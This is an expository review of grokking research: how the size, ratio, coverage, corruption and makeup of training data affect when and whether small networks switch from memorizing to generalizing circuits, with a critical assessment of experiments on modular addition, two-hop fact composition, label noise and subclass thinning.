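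In the clearest case, Gromov trained a small two-layer network on modular addition by plain gradient descent, without weight decay or any other penalty. The network grokked the task, and its weights formed the same sort of periodic pattern that appears with weight decay. The norm of the weights started to grow when the network began to generalize. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) likewise finds that networks without weight decay concentrate on a few frequencies, though it describes this evidence as very superficial.

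Weight decay does help, though. When Singh and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 30% of the table, those with weight decay grokked, while those without it did not within 15,000 iterations. This does not necessarily conflict with the ungrokking curves that overlapped at every strength of weight decay. Those curves show which circuit survives in a network that has already learned the rule, whereas these networks had to learn it from a random start.

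Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent tends toward efficient circuits even without a penalty, and that weight decay strengthens this bias. This would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow. The guess is reasonable, and other researchers have found that gradient descent can favor some solutions over others in this way. But nobody in this line of work has measured the bias in a grokking network, and without a measurement the guess could be made to fit almost any result. Repeating the ungrokking experiment with weight decay switched off would test it directly. If the guess is right, networks should still return to memorizing at about the same number of examples, but more slowly.

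Even with weight decay, the theory doesn't fully explain the delay before a network switches circuits. It makes sense that the switch should be slower when the two circuits are almost equally efficient. But the delay grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, and Varma and colleagues list the reason among their unsolved puzzles.

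## Changing the mix of facts while holding size fixed

Experiments on a fixed addition table can't separate the number of examples from coverage. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used a task in which the training set can grow while its mix of examples stays the same. They concluded that the mix, not the size, determines how a network groks. Their evidence about size is fairly good, but "mix" can mean at least two things, and their experiments changed both at once.

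### Chaining two facts

The task is to combine two facts into a third. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The network receives *Barack, wife, born in* and has to output *1964*. The input doesn't include Michelle, the *bridge* between the two facts, so the network has to find her internally.

Wang and colleagues used invented facts. Their standard dataset has 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations that lead to randomly chosen entities, for a total of 40,000 single facts. Because the links are random, a network can only memorize the single facts, but it can generalize the rule for combining them.

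The training set contains all the single facts and a random sample of deduced facts. Wang and colleagues reserved 5% of the single facts and drew the training deductions only from the other 38,000, the eligible facts. They then tested the network on new deductions from eligible facts, and separately on deductions from reserved facts, which it had seen only on their own. The ratio φ is the number of deduced facts in the training set divided by the number of eligible facts, so at φ = 9 the network trains on 342,000 deduced facts.

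The network was an eight-layer transformer trained with weight decay. At φ = 7.2, it fitted the training set after about 14,000 updates. Up to that point, its accuracy on new deductions from eligible facts was never above 9.2%, but it approached 100% after roughly fifty times as many updates. Accuracy on deductions from reserved facts did not improve even after 2 million updates.

### Ratio and size

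Wang and colleagues first varied φ with the number of entities fixed at 2,000. Every network fitted its training set within 25,000 updates, but those trained at a higher φ generalized sooner. At φ = 18, accuracy on new deductions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training set.

Raising φ also makes the training set larger. To check whether size was responsible, the researchers fixed φ at 9 and varied the number of entities, which changes the numbers of single and deduced facts in proportion. The gap between fitting the training set and generalizing stayed about the same, and accuracy on reserved facts stayed at zero. They found the same pattern at other values of φ.

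They measured this gap in passes through the training set. With a fixed batch size, a pass through twice as many facts takes twice as many updates, so the gap was longer for the larger sets when measured in updates, the unit Power and colleagues used. The experiment shows that size has little effect on the delay relative to the time needed to fit the data, but the ratio does affect it. Of the three outcomes, then, the data changed *when* the network generalized.

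### Two lookups, one above the other

Wang and colleagues also worked out which circuit forms, using a network trained at φ = 9. They read its internal states by passing them through the output layer, a method called the logit lens, which shows the word that each state most resembles. To find out which states the answer depends on, they replaced activations, the values that a network computes for a particular input:

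1. They ran the network on a question such as *Barack, wife, born in* and recorded its activations.
2. They changed one word so that the answer changed, for example *wife* to *mother*, and recorded the activations again.
3. They reran the original question, but at one layer and one word position they inserted the activation from the second run.

If the answer changes in the third run, it depends on that activation. The researchers repeated this test for 300 training examples and counted how often the answer changed.

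The circuit divides at layer 5. The lower layers look up Barack's wife and store Michelle at the position of the word *wife*, while *born in* stays at its own position. The upper layers combine the two and look up Michelle's year of birth. When the network had only just fitted its training set, Michelle could already be read from layer 5, but replacing that activation rarely changed the answer. Replacing it came to change the answer much more often during the long delay before the network generalized. This suggests that the network learned the first lookup early and the second during the delay.

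Because this analysis covers a single ratio, it doesn't show whether φ affects *which* circuit forms.

### Counting stored facts

Wang and colleagues explain the effect of φ by counting how many facts each circuit stores. The memorizing circuit stores all the single facts and all the deduced facts. The generalizing circuit stores the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy of some of them in its upper layers, namely those used as the second step of a deduction. It therefore stores at most twice as many facts as there are single facts.

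At φ = 9, leaving aside the reserved facts, memorizing requires storing 380,000 facts, while the generalizing circuit stores at most 76,000, a fifth as many. At φ = 18, it stores at most about a tenth as many as memorizing requires. Doubling the number of entities doubles both counts, so their ratio stays the same. If weight decay favors the circuit that stores less, the delay before generalization should depend on φ, not on dataset size. Stronger weight decay also sped up generalization, as this account predicts.

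This is the efficiency argument from modular addition, except that it compares circuits by the facts they store instead of by weight norm. The result is compatible with explanations based on a critical dataset size, although Wang and colleagues present it as a correction to them. New entities bring new facts that the generalizing circuit must also store, unlike extra cells from an addition table, so the critical size should grow in proportion to the number of entities. There could still be a critical size for any given set of entities.

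The count is only a rough guide. It implies that the two circuits need the same weight at φ = 1, but storing a fact in the upper layers might take more or less weight than storing one in the lower layers, and the argument includes no measurement of either.

### Ratio or coverage

In Wang and colleagues' setup, raising the ratio φ also raises coverage, the share of possible deduced facts that appear in training, though they don't discuss this link. Each entity has 20 relations, so a single fact can continue in 20 ways. On average, 95% of these continuations are eligible, which gives 19 possible deduced facts for each eligible single fact, or about 722,000 in all. At φ = 9, the training set contains 342,000 of them, about 47%. In general, coverage is φ divided by 19, so the network that generalized without much delay at φ = 18 had trained on about 95% of possible deductions.

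This calculation doesn't involve the number of entities, so varying that number at a fixed φ also kept coverage fixed. The two experiments would give the same results if coverage were the cause and the ratio only varied along with it. The storage count doesn't depend on how many deductions are possible, so it supports the ratio as the cause, but it is a proposed explanation rather than a separate test. A follow-up on the same task, *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), also gives each entity 20 relations and uses a ratio of 7.2, so it can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of coverage either.

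Varying the number of relations per entity would separate them. If the number of entities changes in the opposite direction, the training sets can even have the same size:

| Entities | Relations per entity | Single facts | Deduced facts at φ = 9 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 342,000 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40,000 | 342,000 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 342,000 | 24% |

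If the delay depends on the ratio, all three networks should generalize after about the same time. If it depends on coverage, the first should generalize much faster than the third. The number of entities also differs, but Wang and colleagues' second experiment suggests this matters little.

A difference between the three networks could also come from the number of continuations that equivalent beginnings share in training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, argue that a network learns to treat two beginnings as equivalent when they lead to the same answers in training. For example, "Barack's wife" and "Craig's sister" both lead to Michelle, and each continuation that appears with both in training, such as *born in*, is evidence that they are interchangeable. In Wang and colleagues' design, two such beginnings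 share on average 19 × 0.47², or about 4.3, continuations at φ = 9. They would share about 8.5 in the first row of the table and about 2.1 in the third.

Chang and colleagues' experiments come close to testing these possibilities. Their task has two random tables, and the result from the first is an input to the second. With n symbols, each table has n² entries, and there are n³ possible questions. They measured how many training questions a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on new ones within 100 passes after fitting its training set. This number would grow as n² if the network needed a fixed ratio of questions to table entries, and as n³ if it needed a fixed coverage of the possible questions. It grew as n^2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required about 4.8 times as many questions, compared with 4 times for a fixed ratio and 8 times for fixed coverage.

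That is much closer to a fixed ratio, though the small excess seems to be real. Chang and colleagues proved that if a network needs k shared continuations to treat two beginnings as equivalent, the required training set grows as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 2, the exponent is 2.25. They also found that networks learned questions with more shared continuations sooner than others in the same training set. Overall ratio and coverage can't explain this, because they are the same for every question in the set. However, the training sets contained no single facts on their own, and because of the 100-pass limit, the threshold partly reflects how fast the networks learn.

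Results on longer chains fit a fixed ratio of questions to facts less well. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained networks on questions that chain four facts and varied how many relations could appear in the first two steps. With one relation at each step, 20,000 training questions were enough. With 20 at each, the network needed about 2 million, although the number of facts grew only two- or threefold. Coverage, the share of possible questions included in training, is harder to rule out as an explanation. The 20,000 questions were half of those possible in the easier version and the 2 million were an eighth of those possible in the harder one, but a smaller set might have worked in the easier version.

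### Facts that never appear in a deduction

For the reserved facts, the data affected *whether* the network generalized at all. This is because the circuit's upper layers need their own copy of any fact used as a second step, and nothing in training leads the network to copy a fact that is never used that way.

If this is right, a reserved fact should still work as a first step. Wang and colleagues used reserved facts for both steps of this test, so their result doesn't show whether it does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment at φ = 7.2 for 3.5 million updates and tested the two steps separately. Accuracy eventually rose above 80% when a reserved fact came first and an eligible fact second, but it stayed near zero when the order was reversed.

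The failure also depends on the architecture and the type of deduction. When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, so that both lookups could use the same stored facts, the network learned to combine reserved facts, although much more slowly than eligible ones. They also trained a standard transformer, without shared weights, to compare two entities, for example by age, and it generalized to reserved facts. Neither fact in a comparison depends on the other, so the network looked up both in its lower layers and needed only one copy of each.

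Changing the data can also be enough in a standard transformer. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) used a smaller version of the task, with 200 entities and φ = 12.6. They showed the network each single fact a second time, with a placeholder that moved the fact to the position of the second step in a deduction. They added no deduced facts, so φ stayed the same, but the network eventually answered the deductions from reserved facts as well.

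They then removed parts of this change. When they repeated only the reserved facts in the new format, the network failed on deductions from them, even though it had seen each of those facts in the right position. It needed the eligible facts in that format too. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the eligible facts connect the new format to the lookup that the network learns from deductions. When they removed all the deduced facts, the network failed on both eligible and reserved facts. These results are good evidence that the format of the facts can determine whether a network generalizes, even when the ratio doesn't change. Their explanation is less certain because they inferred it from the network's accuracy.

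More deduced facts don't always help with reserved ones. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to write out every step of a chain. They varied the balance between single facts and chains separately from the share of facts they reserved. On chains that included reserved facts, training on a mixture gave better accuracy than training on either kind of example alone. The task is different because the network can read the bridge from its own output, but the result is a reason not to assume a high φ helps every kind of generalization.

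### Raising the ratio in real questions

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce the same effect with questions based on Wikipedia. Their source dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has about one deduced fact for every two single facts. They used language models to write more of both. For questions that compare two places, they increased the single facts from 120 to 1,000 and the deduced facts from 60 to 8,000, which raised φ from 0.5 to 8. For questions that chain facts, they increased the single facts from 200 to 800 and the deduced facts from 100 to 5,000, which raised φ from 0.5 to 6.25. They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on each set for up to 300,000 updates.

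On Abramov and colleagues' harder test, accuracy on comparisons rose from 0.59 to 0.96. Accuracy on chained facts rose only from 0.03 to 0.07, although the network scored 0.93 on chains closer to its training examples. They define the harder test in two ways, as new combinations of entities and relations or as deductions from facts that appear in no training deduction. Under the second definition, these results match Wang and colleagues' finding that networks can use such facts in comparisons but not in chains.

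The new data seems to have determined *whether* the network generalized on comparisons within the time allowed, but the intervention was confounded because the comparison set also grew fiftyfold as φ rose and gained new places and wording. Abramov and colleagues also report the best of three seeds, and they judged the result by accuracy without tracing the circuit. A fair test of the ratio would add the same number of new examples while leaving φ at 0.5.

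Their mathematics clarifies why real data has such a low ratio. They show that for two-step deductions in a large random network of facts, φ can't exceed the average number of facts per entity. In one small example, three facts allow only two such deductions, so φ is 0.67 even when the data includes both. The original Wikipedia questions might likewise combine a low ratio with high coverage. If so, the network's failure on them would be evidence against coverage as the cause. But Abramov and colleagues don't report coverage, and a network might fail on 180 examples for many other reasons.

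### What the long wait adds

If enough deduced facts remove the delay, a network that generalizes after a delay might have no better circuit than one that generalizes without it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using Wang and colleagues' data design at φ = 18 and a transformer that shares weights between layers. The network fitted its training set after about 100,000 updates. Over the next 200,000, it began to find the right bridge for deductions from reserved facts, but its answers became reliable only after about a million updates.

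He and colleagues then added training deductions that paired each reserved fact in the test with an eligible one, in both the first and second positions, but they added none of the test questions. The network learned to answer those questions within 300,000 updates. Whenever it answered correctly, the logit lens showed the correct bridge in its middle layers, as it had in the network that trained for longer. By this measure, the added data made the network generalize sooner using the same circuit.

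When He and colleagues added deductions with reserved facts in the second position only, test accuracy still rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the bridge no longer appeared in the middle layers. They call this "fake grokking" and conclude that the network had found another way to the answer. If they are right, the data changed which circuit formed, and accuracy alone would not have shown this.

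However, failing to find the bridge with the logit lens is weak evidence that it is absent. The logit lens detects a bridge only if the network represents it in roughly the form it uses for output, and Chang and colleagues found networks that represented the bridge in other forms. Replacing activations, as Wang and colleagues did, would better test whether the "fake" circuit skips the bridge.

A second experiment gives some independent support. He and colleagues trained the finished networks further on 2,000 new single facts, together with 8,000 old ones and the deductions that follow from those. The networks that had shown a bridge could soon use a new fact as the first step of a deduction. The "fake" network memorized the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones.

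Even the better networks failed when the new fact came second, although they found the correct bridge. With shared weights, one stored copy of each fact should have been enough for both lookups. They may have failed because the second lookup works only if the network's internal representation of the bridge resembles its representation of the same entity given as input. Zhang and colleagues compared these two representations in their own networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.81 in a trained network with shared weights and about 0 in a standard one. Sharing weights evidently encourages this resemblance, but He and colleagues' networks still needed either another long period of training or many more deductions before they could use new facts as the second step.

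## Corrupting labels and thinning out subclasses

The experiments so far added, removed or rearranged true examples. A network can fit false examples only by memorizing them, even after it has learned the rule. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) put wrong answers into the training set for modular addition. They then deleted neurons from the trained networks to find out which were used for the rule and which were used to memorize the wrong answers.

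### A network that adds by squaring

Doshi and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the addition table modulo 97, about 4,700 examples, after replacing 35% of the answers with random numbers. That left about 3,060 correct examples and 1,650 with random answers, nearly all of them wrong. Varma and colleagues had trained networks entirely on random answers to measure the weight norm that memorizing requires, but this network trained on correct and random answers together.

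The network is simpler than a transformer. It has 500 neurons between its input and its output, and each neuron has three lists of 97 weights: U for the first number, V for the second and W for the candidate answers. Given the numbers m and n, neuron k adds two of its weights, squares the sum and uses the result to raise or lower the score of every candidate answer q:

score of q = sum over all k of W_k(q) × (U_k(m) + V_k(n))²

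Gromov had already worked out weights that make this network add almost perfectly. All three of a neuron's lists are cosine waves with the same frequency, and the offset of the output wave is the sum of the offsets of the two input waves. Squaring the sum of two cosines produces their product, so this is another form of the trigonometric procedure. Squaring also produces unwanted terms, but these largely cancel when enough neurons contribute, because they depend on the offsets, which differ from neuron to neuron.

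A neuron that helps to compute the rule should therefore have periodic weights, while one that stores exceptions has no reason to. Doshi and colleagues measured this with the *inverse participation ratio* (IPR), which physicists use to describe how concentrated a wave is. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into frequencies, and if c_j is the strength of frequency j, then

IPR = sum of |c_j|⁴ / (sum of |c_j|²)²

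The IPR is the sum of the squares of each frequency's share of the total squared strength.

| How the squared strength is divided | Calculation | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| All at one frequency | 1² | 1 |
| 80% at one frequency, 5% at each of four others | 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² | 0.65 |
| Evenly over 40 frequencies | 40 × 0.025² | 0.025 |

The usual Fourier transform includes each of these frequencies twice, which halves the figures, so a perfect cosine scores 0.5. The halving doesn't matter here because the scores are only used to compare neurons. A neuron's score is the average over its three lists.

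### Learning the rule and the errors

Doshi and colleagues trained networks on this half-table with different strengths of weight decay. Training accuracy measures agreement with the training labels, including the wrong ones, so a network that gives the true sum for every corrupted example scores only about 65%.

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Treatment of the errors |
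|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Memorizes them |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Memorizes some |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Ignores them |
| 20 | Guessing | Guessing | Loses the rule as well |

A network without weight decay can learn the rule and also store about 1,600 exceptions to it. The generalizing circuit determines its answers on unseen pairs, but the memorized false labels override that circuit on the corrupted ones. For a corrupted example, the network's scores peak at both the true sum and the false label. Without weight decay, the peak at the false label is higher. At a weight decay of 5 the two peaks are about equal, and at 15 the false label's peak is very small.

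These are strong settings for weight decay. At the learning rate that Doshi and colleagues used, a weight decay of 15 shrinks each weight by 15% per update, compared with 0.1% in most of Power and colleagues' runs. At 20, the network first learned the rule without fitting the corrupted labels, then lost what it had learned as its weights shrank toward zero. From its final accuracy alone, the network would seem never to have learned anything.

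Corrupting a label both adds a wrong answer and removes a right one, which confounds the two effects. The 3,060 correct examples cover only about 32.5% of the table. To isolate the effect of the errors, a researcher would have to compare this network with one trained on only 3,060 correct examples. Doshi and colleagues trained networks on 17 sizes of training set at 19 levels of corruption, including clean sets with 30% and 35% of the table, but they don't make this comparison. The missing comparison matters little for the network that learned the rule despite the errors, but much more where corruption seems to prevent generalization, since a shortage of correct examples could also prevent it.

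### Deleting neurons

In the network trained without weight decay, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest IPR, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell, while accuracy on unseen pairs and on the correct training examples stayed high. When they started instead with the highest-IPR neurons, which are the most periodic, the network got worse at unseen pairs but still reproduced the false labels.

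General damage can't explain this, because it would have harmed the most fragile ability first both times. Accuracy on the correct training examples fell along with accuracy on unseen pairs, which suggests that the network was using the rule to work out many of the training answers instead of storing them. In the network with a weight decay of 5, deleting the periodic neurons raised accuracy on the corrupted examples. That network had stored more errors than appeared in its answers, because the periodic neurons had been outweighing them.

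To show that data affects behavior through a circuit, researchers need to change the data and observe a change in the circuit, then change that same part of the circuit and observe a change in behavior. Corrupting the labels and finding more neurons with low IPR is not enough on its own, because those neurons might be a by-product of training with no influence on the network's answers. Deleting them while keeping the data the same tests that influence. But deletion alone would not show that the wrong labels had produced the neurons, because a network trained on clean data might contain them as well.

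Doshi and colleagues' evidence is stronger for the step from circuit to behavior than for the step from data to circuit, because most of their comparisons between neurons use one corrupted dataset under different training settings. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tested seven corruption levels from 0 to 30%, with 15 seeds at each. The networks had 256 neurons and trained on 30% of the same table. As the share of wrong labels rose, the number of strongly periodic neurons fell steadily. The number of correct examples fell too, so this comparison has the same confounder, but it shows that the circuit changes with the data.

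### Why addition produces waves

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the data leads to periodic weights. When the first number is 3, the answer in each correct example is three places after the second number. Each of the other first numbers also corresponds to a shift of some length. A wave keeps its frequency when it shifts, so while the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron grows or shrinks almost independently of the others. The frequency with the most favorable starting weights comes to dominate. Weight decay removes neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough.

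Random labels don't correspond to any consistent shift, so on average they only weaken the push toward waves, in proportion to their share of the examples. With 35% random labels, about 65% of the push remains. This fits the finding that networks can learn the rule from quite badly corrupted data.

For XOR, which compares the binary digits of two numbers and gives a 1 wherever they differ, the same calculation predicts weights with patterns of plus and minus ones instead of waves. Networks trained on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63 developed these patterns. This is evidence that labels can affect which circuit forms, though the new labels also define a new task. The calculation keeps only the terms that are largest when weights are small, so it describes the early growth of a circuit better than the later competition with memorization.

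### When the output hides the rule

Rule neurons and error neurons separate neatly only in some networks. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, and trained networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Keeping only the most periodic neurons helped somewhat when there were few errors, but filtering the frequencies within each neuron helped much more. The filter finds the strongest frequency in a neuron's output weights and removes every other frequency from all three of its lists of weights. After filtering, networks trained on 80% wrong labels were almost perfect on unseen pairs. The removed frequencies could still reproduce most of the wrong labels by themselves, so many neurons must have been carrying both the rule and the errors.

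Swaroop's networks, which also use ReLU, were right on 0.40% of unseen pairs when trained with 30% wrong labels, below the 1.03% expected from guessing. Swaroop took each neuron's main frequency and three offsets and built a new network from ideal waves with those values. The new networks averaged 95.8% accuracy. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, so the procedure doesn't supply the rule by itself.

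Low accuracy on unseen pairs is therefore poor evidence that corrupted data stopped a generalizing circuit from forming. But the rebuilt networks don't show that the whole circuit was there, because they give every wave the same strength and leave out all the other weights. Swaroop also rebuilt networks from the point where they had just fitted their training sets. These reached 67% to 86% accuracy with equal strengths, depending on the corruption, but only 37% to 63% with the strengths the original networks had learned. At that point, the frequencies and offsets were largely in place, but the strengths were not.

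Corruption also changes the order in which a network learns. Liu and Lu found that networks initially fit wrong labels faster than right ones, the reverse of what many researchers expect. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* attributes this to repeated answers. In a correct addition table, each answer appears exactly once in every row and column. A random answer can repeat one already in its row or column, and two examples that share an answer and one of their numbers strengthen some of the same weights. In a full table with 10% random labels, a randomly labeled example shares its answer and one of its numbers with about two other examples on average, compared with about 0.2 for a correctly labeled example.

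Image networks may also learn more than their answers show. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image networks on partly shuffled labels and then classified test images from the activity of the hidden layers. In one network, this raised accuracy by as much as 119% over the network's own answers, more than doubling it. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic results because similar images tend to cause similar activity in a network whatever labels it was trained on, so a method can group them correctly without having found a circuit for recognizing them.

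### One corrupted dataset, several remedies

Doshi and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each update, on the same half-table with 35% of its labels corrupted. Moderate dropout, like weight decay, made the networks ignore more of the errors and gave them more periodic neurons. This is probably because the rule needs at most 49 frequencies, so 500 neurons can supply about ten copies of each and losing a few does little harm, whereas a memorized error has no such backup. With very strong dropout, the network could neither learn the rule nor memorize all the errors.

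Batch normalization led to similar behavior through a different change in the circuit. This method standardizes each neuron's output over a small batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Doshi and colleagues examined it on 65% of the table, with 20% of the labels corrupted. The network had about as many low-IPR neurons as one without batch normalization, but the learned factors reduced their output and amplified that of the periodic neurons. Some of the benefit may come from the small batches, since training with them made networks ignore more errors even without normalization.

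| Method | What happens to the error neurons |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | Most of them become periodic |
| Dropout | Most of them become periodic, at moderate strength |
| Batch normalization | They remain, with less influence on the output |

Weight decay can also determine whether a network generalizes despite the same label errors. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes networks trained on 80% of the table modulo 113, with a tenth of the labels randomized. Without weight decay, they fitted every training label and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, they fitted the training labels and also learned the rule. At 0.0005, they learned the rule without fitting the randomized labels, and at 0.001 they failed to learn.

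This seems to conflict with Doshi and colleagues' network, which needed no weight decay to learn the rule despite far more errors. The loss function probably explains much of the difference. Doshi and colleagues used the squared difference between the scores and their targets, while these networks used cross-entropy. When they switched to cross-entropy, their networks needed much more regularization and ignored the errors only within a narrow range of weight decay. Networks with ReLU neurons also needed more regularization than those with squaring neurons.

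The number of neurons also matters. With plenty of data, the 500-neuron network ignored some label errors even without regularization. A network with 5,000 squaring neurons did not, which Doshi and colleagues attributed to its greater capacity to memorize.

Weight decay also led one-layer transformers, three-layer ReLU networks and a network trained on handwritten digits to ignore errors. Dropout worked poorly in all three. Batch normalization let the three-layer networks learn the rule alongside the errors but never led them to ignore the errors.

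### Thinning out subclasses

In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) changed which kinds of input the training set contained, rather than corrupting its labels, and kept its total size fixed. They did this to support their bold claim that a small training set causes grokking only by creating a *distribution shift*, a difference between the makeup of the training data and that of the test data.

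Their main task has no arithmetic in it. The inputs are points in a space with 117 dimensions, grouped in eight clusters whose centers are all equally far apart. There are four classes with two clusters each, and the network has to name the class of a point. Carvalho and colleagues call the clusters subclasses. To thin some of them out, they use two formulas:

examples per thinned subclass = f × T / (f × a + b), rounded up

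examples per other subclass = T / (f × a + b), rounded down

T is the total number of training examples, a is the number of thinned subclasses, b is the number of others, and f is the size of a thinned subclass relative to an unthinned one. In their example, T is 2,000, f is 0.2, and one subclass in each class is thinned, so a and b are both 4. The divisor is 4.8, which gives 84 examples for each of the four thinned subclasses and 416 for each of the other four, or 2,000 in total.

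When Carvalho and colleagues removed the chosen subclasses completely, test accuracy stayed on a plateau. When they kept a few examples (f = 0.2 or even 0.01), the network first fitted its training set and generalized later. The total number of examples was the same, so the makeup of the data affected *whether* the network generalized.

Networks almost unavoidably fail when a cluster has no training examples, because all the clusters are equally far apart and nothing in the remaining data indicates which class the missing one belongs to. In a second dataset, each class has ten subclasses, which lie closer to each other than to those of other classes. Networks trained on this dataset generalized late even when some subclasses were completely absent from training. A network therefore needs some information about a missing subclass, but that information can come from the subclass's position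 relative to others rather than from examples of it.

### Is a shift the cause?

Keeping the total fixed doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. If 2,000 examples were divided evenly, each subclass would have 250. Thinning cuts some subclasses to 84, so the network sees fewer examples of them, and the training set also no longer matches the test set. The small number alone might cause the delay. Carvalho and colleagues' runs with balanced data suggest this, because the late improvement grew as the whole training set shrank.

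They also found late generalization with 4,000 and 5,000 examples when f was very small, and they take this as evidence that grokking doesn't require a small dataset. But with 4,000 examples, f at 0.01 and one thinned subclass per class, each thinned subclass has 10 examples and each of the others has 990, so the part of the dataset that the network is slow to learn is still tiny.

A balanced training set with 84 examples of every subclass, 672 in all, would help separate the two explanations. If the network took just as long to get the formerly thinned subclasses right, the delay could be explained without the mismatch. If it generalized much sooner, that would support the shift account.

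Carvalho and colleagues could reply that a small balanced sample also differs from the test set by chance, but so does every incomplete sample. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024) trained a linear model to copy another linear model. They drew training and test inputs from the same normal distribution and counted an answer as correct if its error was below a threshold. The model still grokked, because a finite sample varies by chance more in some directions than in others, even when the full distribution varies equally in all of them, and the model learns slowly along the directions in which its sample varies little.

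The size of this effect depends on λ, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. Late in training, if λ is below 1, the test loss is about 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 examples, λ is 0.1 and this factor is about 2. With 1,111 examples, λ is 0.9 and the factor is about 380, so the training loss falls below the threshold long before the test loss does.

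Carvalho and colleagues cite this work as support, although it involves no distribution shift in the ordinary sense. If the term covers chance differences between a sample and its source, every incomplete training set has a shift, and saying that small samples act through a shift adds little. The claim would become testable with a measure of the shift that predicts the delay better than the number of examples does. Levi and colleagues have a formula of this kind for their linear model, but it depends on the number of examples, which is supposed to be secondary in the shift account.

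Carvalho and colleagues also multiplied all the initial weights by 8, which favored a delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on handwritten digits with two nonstandard choices, enlarging the initial weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. The thinned subclasses may well have contributed to the delay, but the experiments don't show that they would cause one with ordinary initial weights.

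Carvalho and colleagues leave the analysis of weights to future work, so their experiment links data to accuracy without identifying a circuit. This gap matters more here than it would for modular addition, where earlier work shows what a generalizing circuit looks like. A linear boundary can separate the classes in their experiment, so late generalization might only mean that this boundary takes a long time to reach the right position. In Levi and colleagues' model, one linear map moves smoothly toward its target throughout training, and accuracy jumps late only because of the threshold for counting an output as correct.

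## Same data, different outcomes

The experiments so far changed the training set and looked for a change in the network. Keeping the training set fixed and seeing what still varies is just as useful. Networks trained on the same data don't all learn the same circuit, so the data alone doesn't determine which circuit a network learns.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. They trained each network on 80% of the 3,481 pairs with the same weight decay, and kept only the networks that got every remaining pair right. Some seemed to use the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Others used a procedure that nobody had described before, the pizza.

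Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle. The clock procedure then adds the two angles, while the pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two points, which usually lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 8 and 8 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2 from the center, and the midpoint of the third is at 8, directly opposite 2. All pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can get the answer from the line alone.

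With w = 2πk/59 for a frequency k, the pizza works as follows.

1. The input layer places a and b on the circle, as in the clock.
2. The network averages the two points, which gives cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. It takes absolute values, so that opposite points on a line count as the same, and combines them using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. This turns the half angle w(a+b)/2 into the full angle w(a+b).
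4. The score of a candidate answer c is then roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The clock's score is cos(w(a+b−c)), without the first factor, which weakens the pizza's score when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. On a clock face, 5 and 11 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the pairs that come closest the factor is only about 0.027. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in one pizza network, it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

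Because of the same weakness, the score a pizza network gives the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, so the pizza algorithm can be identified from the network's outputs. When one circle in that network was isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

Which procedure a network learned depended mainly on attention, the part of a transformer that computes how much information each position takes from the others. The clock has to multiply values from a by values from b, which attention makes possible. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of ordinary attention and a constant version that just adds the inputs. Networks with mostly constant attention formed pizzas and those with mostly ordinary attention formed clocks, with a fairly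 sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched to clocks. At a width of 1,024, the researchers got a pizza even with fully ordinary attention, after several tries.

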